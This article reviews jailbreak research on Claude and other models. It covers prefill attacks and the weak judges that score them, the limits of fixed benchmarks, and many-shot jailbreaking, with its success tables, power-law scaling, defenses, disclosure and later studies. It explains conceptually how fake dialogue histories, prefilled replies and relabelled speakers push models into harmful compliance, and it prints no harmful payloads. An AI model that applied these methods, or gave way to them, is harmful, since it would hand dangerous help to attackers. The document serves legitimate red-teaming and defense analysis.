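The attack's prompt includes an outline for the answer, with numbered steps for the model to fill in. In the published examples, Claude 2.1 sometimes agreed to help and then copied the outline without filling it in. These replies contain no harmful information, but GPT-4 scored them 10 out of 10, and the rule-based judge accepted them because they contain no refusal.

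Allowing 100 tries per request makes such mistakes matter far more. If the judge wrongly marked 5% of harmless replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear jailbroken on about 99% of requests. The judge's actual error rate is unknown. Andriushchenko and colleagues inspected the replies by hand and found many false positives only on Claude 2.1, but they don't give a corrected success rate. They also compared four judges on ten other models and found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B agreed completely. That comparison included no Claude models, so it doesn't show how many of Claude 2.1's failures were real.

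The 14% and 64% may also include false positives. Prefilling sometimes worked on Claude 2.1, but the 100% is not evidence that it worked on every request.

### Why fixed attacks can't put a ceiling on the risk

No attack in HarmBench had succeeded on more than 4.8% of requests with Claude 2. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite results in which a method that rewrites requests using human persuasion techniques had a 92% success rate on GPT-4 but 0% on Claude 2.0. Their own attack succeeded on all 50 requests with Claude 2.0 within ten tries.

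The requests and judges differ, but there is also a simple logical reason for the gap. A benchmark measures the attacks its designers included, while a real attacker can use any attack that exists or invent a new one:

share broken by the attacks tested ≤ share broken by any possible attack.

A test can therefore prove that a model is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. Suppose the tutor withstands 18 known tricks, and the pupil then notices that the homework form lets pupils type the start of the tutor's reply. The tutor's perfect record against the other tricks doesn't show whether this one will work.

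HarmBench fixed its list of attack methods in advance, and nobody running it looked for features specific to Claude. Some methods on the list still adapted to the target, such as PAIR, which rewrites its prompts after each refusal. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose a different combination of methods for each model but did not vary it between requests.

Their clearest example is the Mistral model that Mazeika and colleagues had trained to refuse requests with GCG suffixes. The usual prompt worked on 8% of requests, and adding a suffix raised this only to 12%. The researchers reasoned that the model had learned to refuse the particular format of a request followed by a suffix, so they switched to a prompt containing an example of a harmful answer. This worked on 90% of requests, and on 100% with a suffix added. The example prompt alone never worked on Llama 2 Chat, so testing it only on that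 model would have made it seem ineffective.

The same was true of GPT-4o. The standard prompt never worked on it, but a version rewritten for that model succeeded on 72% of requests, and adding suffixes found by search raised that to 100%.

OpenAI let developers see the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, so attackers could improve a suffix step by step without access to the weights. Anthropic did not reveal these probabilities, which blocked that search on Claude, but unlike OpenAI, it let developers prefill replies. People who used only Anthropic's chat website couldn't prefill a reply, so these results apply to developers rather than to every user.

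Adaptive tests are a poor way to rank models. Nearly every model in the study ended with an attack success rate at or near 100%, although the effort required varied a great deal. The handwritten prompt worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo every time, while Claude 2.1 resisted most requests on the first try, even with prefilling. HarmBench is better for comparing Claude 2 with its competitors under equal conditions. The adaptive results are more useful to a company deciding whether a determined attacker could get through.

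### Measurements and defenses since 2024

Prefilling remains very effective on open models, where an attacker controls the software that generates the reply. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) compares it with GCG on 100 AdvBench requests and three open models, each of which refused more than 93% of the requests without an attack. Every prefilled opening did better than GCG. The best opening succeeded on 98% of requests with Qwen but was much less effective on Llama and Gemma. Testing a single opening can therefore underestimate the danger.

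*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) uses 23 kinds of opening. *Prefill-level Jailbreak* (2025) describes a version of the attack in which a second language model optimizes the opening, much as PAIR optimizes prompts.

Developers can also train models to refuse even after a reply has begun with harmful text. Qi and colleagues added training examples that begin with a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal, and report that this often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that improved resistance to prefilling. Averaged over three models, the method suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of the reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

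*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that models may still recognize harm after they have begun to comply. When the researchers interrupted a harmful reply with the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the model's internal activity at that marker clearly distinguished harmful text from harmless text. The signal grew stronger further into the reply but was much weaker at the ordinary words. This complicates the first-tokens account, since a model can have the information it needs to stop and still continue.

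Anthropic later removed prefilling from its newest models. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, launched on 5 February 2026, does not support it. A week earlier, Anthropic had made structured outputs generally available, which gave developers another way to get JSON. With Claude Fable 5.2, a prefilled reply returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead.

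Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls prefilling "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", though it doesn't say that misuse was the reason for the change. Developers can still make up whole earlier turns in which Claude appears to cooperate with harmful requests. Anthropic says Opus 4.6 is less vulnerable to this than other models, but not immune.

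## Many-shot jailbreaking on long-context Claude models

Developers who send Claude a conversation can invent the earlier turns and the first words of Claude's next reply. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested what happens when an attacker invents hundreds of turns in which an assistant answers harmful questions. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their main target was Claude 2.0.

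Many-shot jailbreaking succeeded against Claude 2.0 on 31% of HarmBench's 200 ordinary harmful requests, compared with 2% for PAIR, the most successful earlier attack.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. If the prompt lists twenty English words, each followed by its French translation, and ends with a new English word, the model will usually supply the French. The model's weights don't change, and the effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

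Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability to teach a model to comply with harmful requests. The attacker fills a prompt with a long series of made-up exchanges, called shots, in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant helps. The prompt ends with the real request. In the school example, the pupil would paste in a fake transcript of the tutor giving away the answers to 200 sums, and then ask for 17 × 24.

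The researchers generated the examples with a model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Outsiders could use a similar open model. The researchers then shuffled the exchanges, formatted them as a conversation and sent it to Claude as a single query. The standard attack needed a developer interface because ChatGPT and claude.ai did not let users insert a fake conversation history.

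### Why the attack needed a longer context window

Other researchers had already tried this attack with a handful of examples, but so few have almost no effect on Claude 2.0. At the start of 2023, context windows had little room for more. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), they held about 4,000 tokens then, and by April 2024 some held a million or more.

The longest prompts in the main test had 205 shots and nearly 70,000 tokens, about 340 per shot. Claude's original 9,000-token window would have held about 26 shots of that length. With 16 shots, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to at most 6% of requests in any category, so the attack would have been weak before Anthropic enlarged the window in May 2023.

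### Results on Claude 2.0

For the main test, the same unrestricted model wrote about 2,500 harmful questions in each of four categories, based on AI companies' usage policies. The researchers checked 200 from each category by hand. Claude 2.0 itself sorted the replies into refusals and harmful answers, using about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 replies.

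The table gives the attack success rate for each category.

| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A developer who tested Claude 2.0 with eight shots would have concluded that the attack didn't work. The attack's success rates were still rising at 205 shots, so the rates measured there aren't a maximum. But Claude 2.0 still refused 27% to 61% of these requests at 205 shots, depending on the category, so the claim in the paper's summary figure that the attack "works consistently with 256 shots" is too strong for them.

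The attack had a higher success rate in two other tests. In one, the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, such as someone looking for a new guitar. With around eight shots, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time, and with 256 shots it did so more than 90% of the time. The other test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism. With more than 128 shots, Claude 2.0 gave the malevolent answer nearly every time.

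These two tests show how thoroughly the examples can change Claude's behavior, but they are weaker evidence of danger. An insult doesn't give anyone the means to do harm, and a model can answer a yes-or-no question malevolently with one word.

A separate part of the team produced the HarmBench result with its own code. The attack used 128 shots, taken from harmful answers that other models had given in HarmBench's published data. Rewording the example requests with other jailbreaks raised the success rate from 31% to around 40%.

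The team used GPT-4 as the judge instead of HarmBench's judge. The two agreed on 91% of past replies, and when they disagreed, HarmBench's judge was usually the one that labeled the reply harmful. The change of judge is therefore unlikely to explain the large improvement over PAIR.

### GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on yes-or-no questions about psychopathy. About 128 shots were enough to make every model give psychopathic answers almost all the time, although Llama 2's context window of 4,096 tokens limited how many shots it could take. The researchers left out Google's models because Google did not provide the probabilities they needed.

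Claude 2.0 showed no clear advantage under this attack, unlike in most of the 2023 tests. However, every model ended up near 100%, so the test can't be used to rank them. The harmful requests would have made a better comparison, but the paper reports those results only for Claude 2.0.

### Changing the format and the topic

A company could try to detect the attack by looking for a long run of labels marking the user's and the assistant's turns. The researchers therefore swapped the two labels, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked in the insult test and seemed to become more effective, possibly because the new formats were unlike the conversations used in safety training.

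The researchers also replaced the speaker labels with "banana" and "orange" and examined the model's internal activity. Over the first few exchanges, its representations of the two fruit names came to resemble those of the standard labels. The model had inferred from the pattern which word stood for which speaker, so an attacker can easily bypass a filter that removes only the standard labels.

The topic of the examples mattered more than their format. An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon may not have any to use as examples, so the researchers tried examples on other subjects. The attack failed on requests for deception when all of the examples were about discrimination, but it worked about as well with examples from every category except deception as it did with deception included. In most other categories, leaving out the target topic weakened the attack, but the success rate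 kept rising as more examples were added.

Combining the attack with older jailbreaks had mixed results. Adding an agreeable opening to every reply, an idea from Wei and colleagues' work on competing objectives, made the attack more successful at every prompt length. A GCG suffix helped greatly with no examples but much less in a long prompt.

### The power law

An attack can make progress before its measured success rate rises. If more examples raise the chance of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand, a test with a few hundred questions will probably show 0% both times. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability the model assigned to prewritten harmful answers. GCG's loss also uses the probability of prewritten text, but only for the opening of a reply.

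They found that this loss followed a power law:

−E[log P(harmful response | n-shot prompt)] = C × n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots.
- P is the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful response after a prompt with n shots.
- log is the logarithm, and the minus sign makes the result positive. A lower value is better for the attacker.
- E means the average over many requests and sets of examples.
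- C sets the height of the curve. With one shot, the loss is C + K.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the loss falls as the attacker adds shots.
- K is a floor that the loss approaches but never passes, however long the prompt.

If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log(loss) = log C − α × log n,

which is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales. C determines the line's intercept and α its slope. All five models settled into such a line in the psychopathy test once they had enough shots.

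A developer can use the law to estimate the effect of a long attack by measuring a shorter one. But the law does not directly predict the success rate, because it describes the probability of particular answers and a model can comply in other words. It also fails for a prompt with no examples, since n^(−α) is infinite when n is zero. The paper's appendix gives a modified formula that stays finite and fits short prompts better.

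### The same law on harmless tasks

The researchers also tested the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0 on six tests unrelated to safety, including trivia, logic and common-sense questions. As they added correctly answered examples, the loss on the next answer fell along a power law, as it had for harmful answers.

This suggests that the jailbreak works through ordinary in-context learning. If so, it will be hard to remove, because a model that can't learn from examples in its prompt is much less useful. A customer relies on the same ability when they use examples to show the model how to sort support messages.

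The evidence isn't conclusive, since different processes can produce curves of the same shape. The researchers also analyzed a simplified model in which one component averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples, n, grows, the average stabilizes and the expected success rate approaches its limit, with a gap proportional to 1/n. This shows that a simple mechanism could produce a power law, but the researchers did not test whether Claude uses it.

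### Whether larger models are easier to attack

Larger models often learn faster from examples. Among Claude 2.0 models of different sizes, the larger ones tended to have higher exponents and need fewer shots. HarmBench had found no link between size and robustness within families of open models, but it did not include this attack. A weakness that depends on how well a model learns from examples could plausibly grow with size even if other weaknesses don't.

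The effect of model size may depend on the task. The paper's appendix describes an older series of models with up to 52 billion parameters. On two harmless tests, one of truthfulness and one of grade-school maths, a formula with the same exponent for every model size fit the results well, and larger models differed only in having a lower floor. The formula did not fit the results of the psychopathy test.

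### Raising the curve without flattening it

Anthropic's usual training methods raised the intercept but did not reduce the exponent. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose K is zero and the loss is

C × n^(−a), with C = 10 and a = 0.5.

Since n^(−0.5) is 1 divided by the square root of n, the loss is 10 with one shot, 5 with four and 1 with 100. If the model starts giving harmful answers when the loss reaches 1, the attacker needs 100 shots.

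Safety training now doubles C to 20. With 100 shots, the loss is 2 and the attack fails. But with 400 shots, the loss is 20 / 20 = 1, and the attack works again. With this exponent, doubling C always quadruples the number of shots needed to reach the same loss.

At 340 tokens per shot, 400 shots would take about 136,000 tokens, which is too long for Claude 2.0's 100,000-token context window but fits in Claude 2.1's 200,000-token window. A company could make its model safe against the longest attack that fits in its context window and then undo that protection by enlarging the window.

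Lowering the exponent a increases the number of shots needed far more. If C stays at 10 and a falls to 0.25, the attacker would need 10,000 shots. If a were zero, extra shots would have no effect.

Multiplying C by r multiplies the number of shots needed by r^(1/a). If a were 0.1, doubling C would require 1,024 times as many shots, which could be enough protection in practice. Anil and colleagues accept that a higher intercept might protect models with limited context windows, but they worry that an attacker can add another jailbreak, which lowers the intercept again.

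### What the training experiments covered

The researchers first tracked how the curves changed during Anthropic's general training, both supervised fine-tuning (in which a model imitates good answers) and reinforcement learning. Harmful answers became less likely in response to short prompts, but each added shot helped the attacker as much as before.

The researchers then trained the model on harmless replies to attack prompts with up to ten shots and tested it on prompts with up to 30. The intercept rose, but the exponent hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model had the same result, also using attacks of up to ten shots.

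The model did learn to give harmless answers without needing harmless examples to encourage it. Harmful examples still pulled it away from those answers.

These experiments show that training on short attacks does not prevent longer ones. They don't show what training on attacks with 100 or 200 shots would do, and the researchers say a different kind of training might work better.

### A warning before and after the prompt

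A much simpler defense had a much larger effect, reducing the attack success rate from 61% to 2% with 205 shots. In a paragraph before the user's prompt, the researchers told Claude that the question might be a trick and that it was free to refuse. After the prompt, they added a short reminder of its principles. The defense worked about as well on shorter attacks.

Another defense, which put 20 examples of refusals before the user's prompt, lowered the rate only from 61% to 54% against an attack with 205 harmful examples. The researchers thought it impractical to keep adding refusals to match the length of each attack.

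The paper's main text says the test questions came from the deception category, but its appendix says they were 256 questions from all the categories. The appendix is probably right. In the main test, the same attack had succeeded on 73% of deceptive requests and on an average of 59% across the four categories.

The 2% figure has two important limits. The paper gives no figures for how the warning affected harmless requests, and a model warned that the user may be tricking it could easily refuse too much. The paper also reports no attack designed to beat the warning, such as one with examples in which the assistant receives a similar warning and helps anyway.

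### Disclosure and what Anthropic deployed

Anthropic published the attack on 2 April 2024, after privately briefing academic researchers and competing companies. It said it did so because the attack was simple enough for others to find soon, wider knowledge of it would speed up the search for a fix, and current models did not yet pose truly catastrophic risks.

The company said it had already put some mitigations in place but did not say which ones. It reported the most success with methods that classify or change a prompt before the model sees it, and gave the fall from 61% to 2% as an example.

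The published rates are for Claude 2.0, although Anthropic had already released Claude 3 by April 2024. Anthropic said only that it was still studying how such defenses affected the usefulness of its models, including Claude 3. The 73% rate was therefore measured on a model that would soon be obsolete, without the protections Anthropic had added around its products.

Shortening the context window would have stopped the attack completely. Anthropic rejected this because customers would have lost the benefits of long prompts.

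### A later attempt to flatten the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training could reduce the slope after all. Panickssery had also worked on the original study. The pair fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples that mixed ordinary conversations with many-shot attacks ending in a proper reply. In half of the attacks, the fake conversation used invented labels for the two speakers.

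In the insult test, 48 shots made the original model reply inappropriately at least 96% of the time, compared with 3% or less after the training. On one set of harmful questions, the rate fell from about 45% to 2%. The training did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked harmful, and the model could still learn a harmless number task from examples.

They also tested input sanitization, which removes the real speaker labels from a user's text, forcing the attacker to invent some. This alone stopped nearly all attacks with harmful questions but left the insult rate above 50%. They suspect the small model couldn't follow the invented labels, in which case sanitization would protect a larger model less.

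Ackerman and Panickssery think their training succeeded because it included invented labels, but the number of shots used in training and testing may matter as much. They trained on attacks with up to 65 shots and tested on attacks with up to 48. The original study used up to ten shots in training and up to 30 in testing, so only that study tested whether protection extended to attacks much longer than those in training.

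On one of their four data sets, the slope became shallower but did not disappear. From that slope, they projected that the trained model would begin to fail at about 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens. They did not test this because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens, although other researchers have run the same model with up to 128,000 tokens.

### Stronger examples

In *PANDAS*, Ma, Pan and Farahmand (2025) made the attack more effective without adding shots. They inserted thanks from the fake user between exchanges, added a refusal that the user then corrects, and searched automatically for the best mix of topics. With 64 shots on Llama 3.1 8B and three tries per request, these changes raised the success rate on AdvBench from 45% to 74%.

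The plain attack was slightly weaker with 128 shots (42%) than with 64, so the steady rise seen on Claude 2.0 doesn't hold for every model. Ma and colleagues suggest that a small model may use very long prompts poorly, or that Meta's training against long attacks had focused on certain lengths.

They also tried a system prompt reminding the model to behave safely, similar to Anthropic's warning. It barely helped, lowering the success rate of a 64-shot attack from 48% to 42% on a set of 50 requests. One likely reason is that the reminder came before the examples, while Anthropic had placed warnings before and after them.

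### Whether the examples need to be harmful

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, challenged the idea that models learn to comply from the examples. They tested Llama and Qwen models with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. Repeating a single exchange or filling the prompt with meaningless placeholder text also worked. Prompt length mattered more than the number of examples.

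However, most of their prompts began with a jailbreak instruction. The filler may have weakened the model's resistance to that instruction without teaching the model anything. When the researchers used a safe instruction instead, the models mostly resisted, although the attack's success rate rose again near the maximum length.

The original results on Claude 2.0 also suggest that length is not the whole explanation. Long prompts about discrimination did not produce deceptive answers, but varied prompts did. Kim and colleagues found no benefit from variety, but they did not test Claude. Long prompts may therefore weaken models both by teaching a harmful pattern and by making safety training less reliable.

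*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (Shah, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that length alone can help an attacker. Adding long passages of harmless text to harmful requests raised success rates on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini models. The position of the request within the text also affected success rates.

The researchers also compared many-shot jailbreaking with Best-of-N sampling, in which an attacker keeps sending variations of a request until one gets a harmful answer. Both methods use computing power, one to read longer prompts and the other to make more attempts. For the same amount of computing power, a longer prompt could be the better choice. An attacker can also use both methods.

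### Many-shot attacks in 2026

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack on newer models, but not on Claude. It succeeded on about 10% of HarmBench requests with both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. With 256 shots, it reached 11% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12% on DeepSeek-V3.

Other attacks that use the conversation's history worked much better. One that gradually steers a conversation toward a harmful request succeeded 46% of the time on GPT-4o. So these models had become fairly resistant to a block of fake examples but were still vulnerable to other manipulation through context.

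The researchers also tracked internal activity in two small open models while adding harmful examples. The activity for one fixed harmful request moved steadily from the region typical of harmful prompts toward the region typical of harmless ones, and by 16 shots it was entirely on the harmless side. The researchers argue that each example acts like a small, temporary step of harmful fine-tuning. Their derivation of this relies on an approximation, but it fits the finding that more shots have a larger effect.

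Their defense adds one example of a refusal after the user's request. On Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the attack success rate from 64% to 4%, while the same example placed before the attack lowered it only to 58%. This helps explain the earlier results on Claude 2.0, where 20 refusals at the start had little effect but a warning before and after the attack had a large one. Most of that effect may have come from the short reminder at the end.

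Chen and colleagues say their defense works by pulling the model's internal activity for the request back toward the harmful region. That can't be quite right, because these models process each token using only the text before it. A refusal placed after the request can't change how the model represents the request, though it can still influence the reply.

The most recent evidence on Claude concerns jailbreaks in general. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the testers ran, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either costing less than an estimated $14,000.
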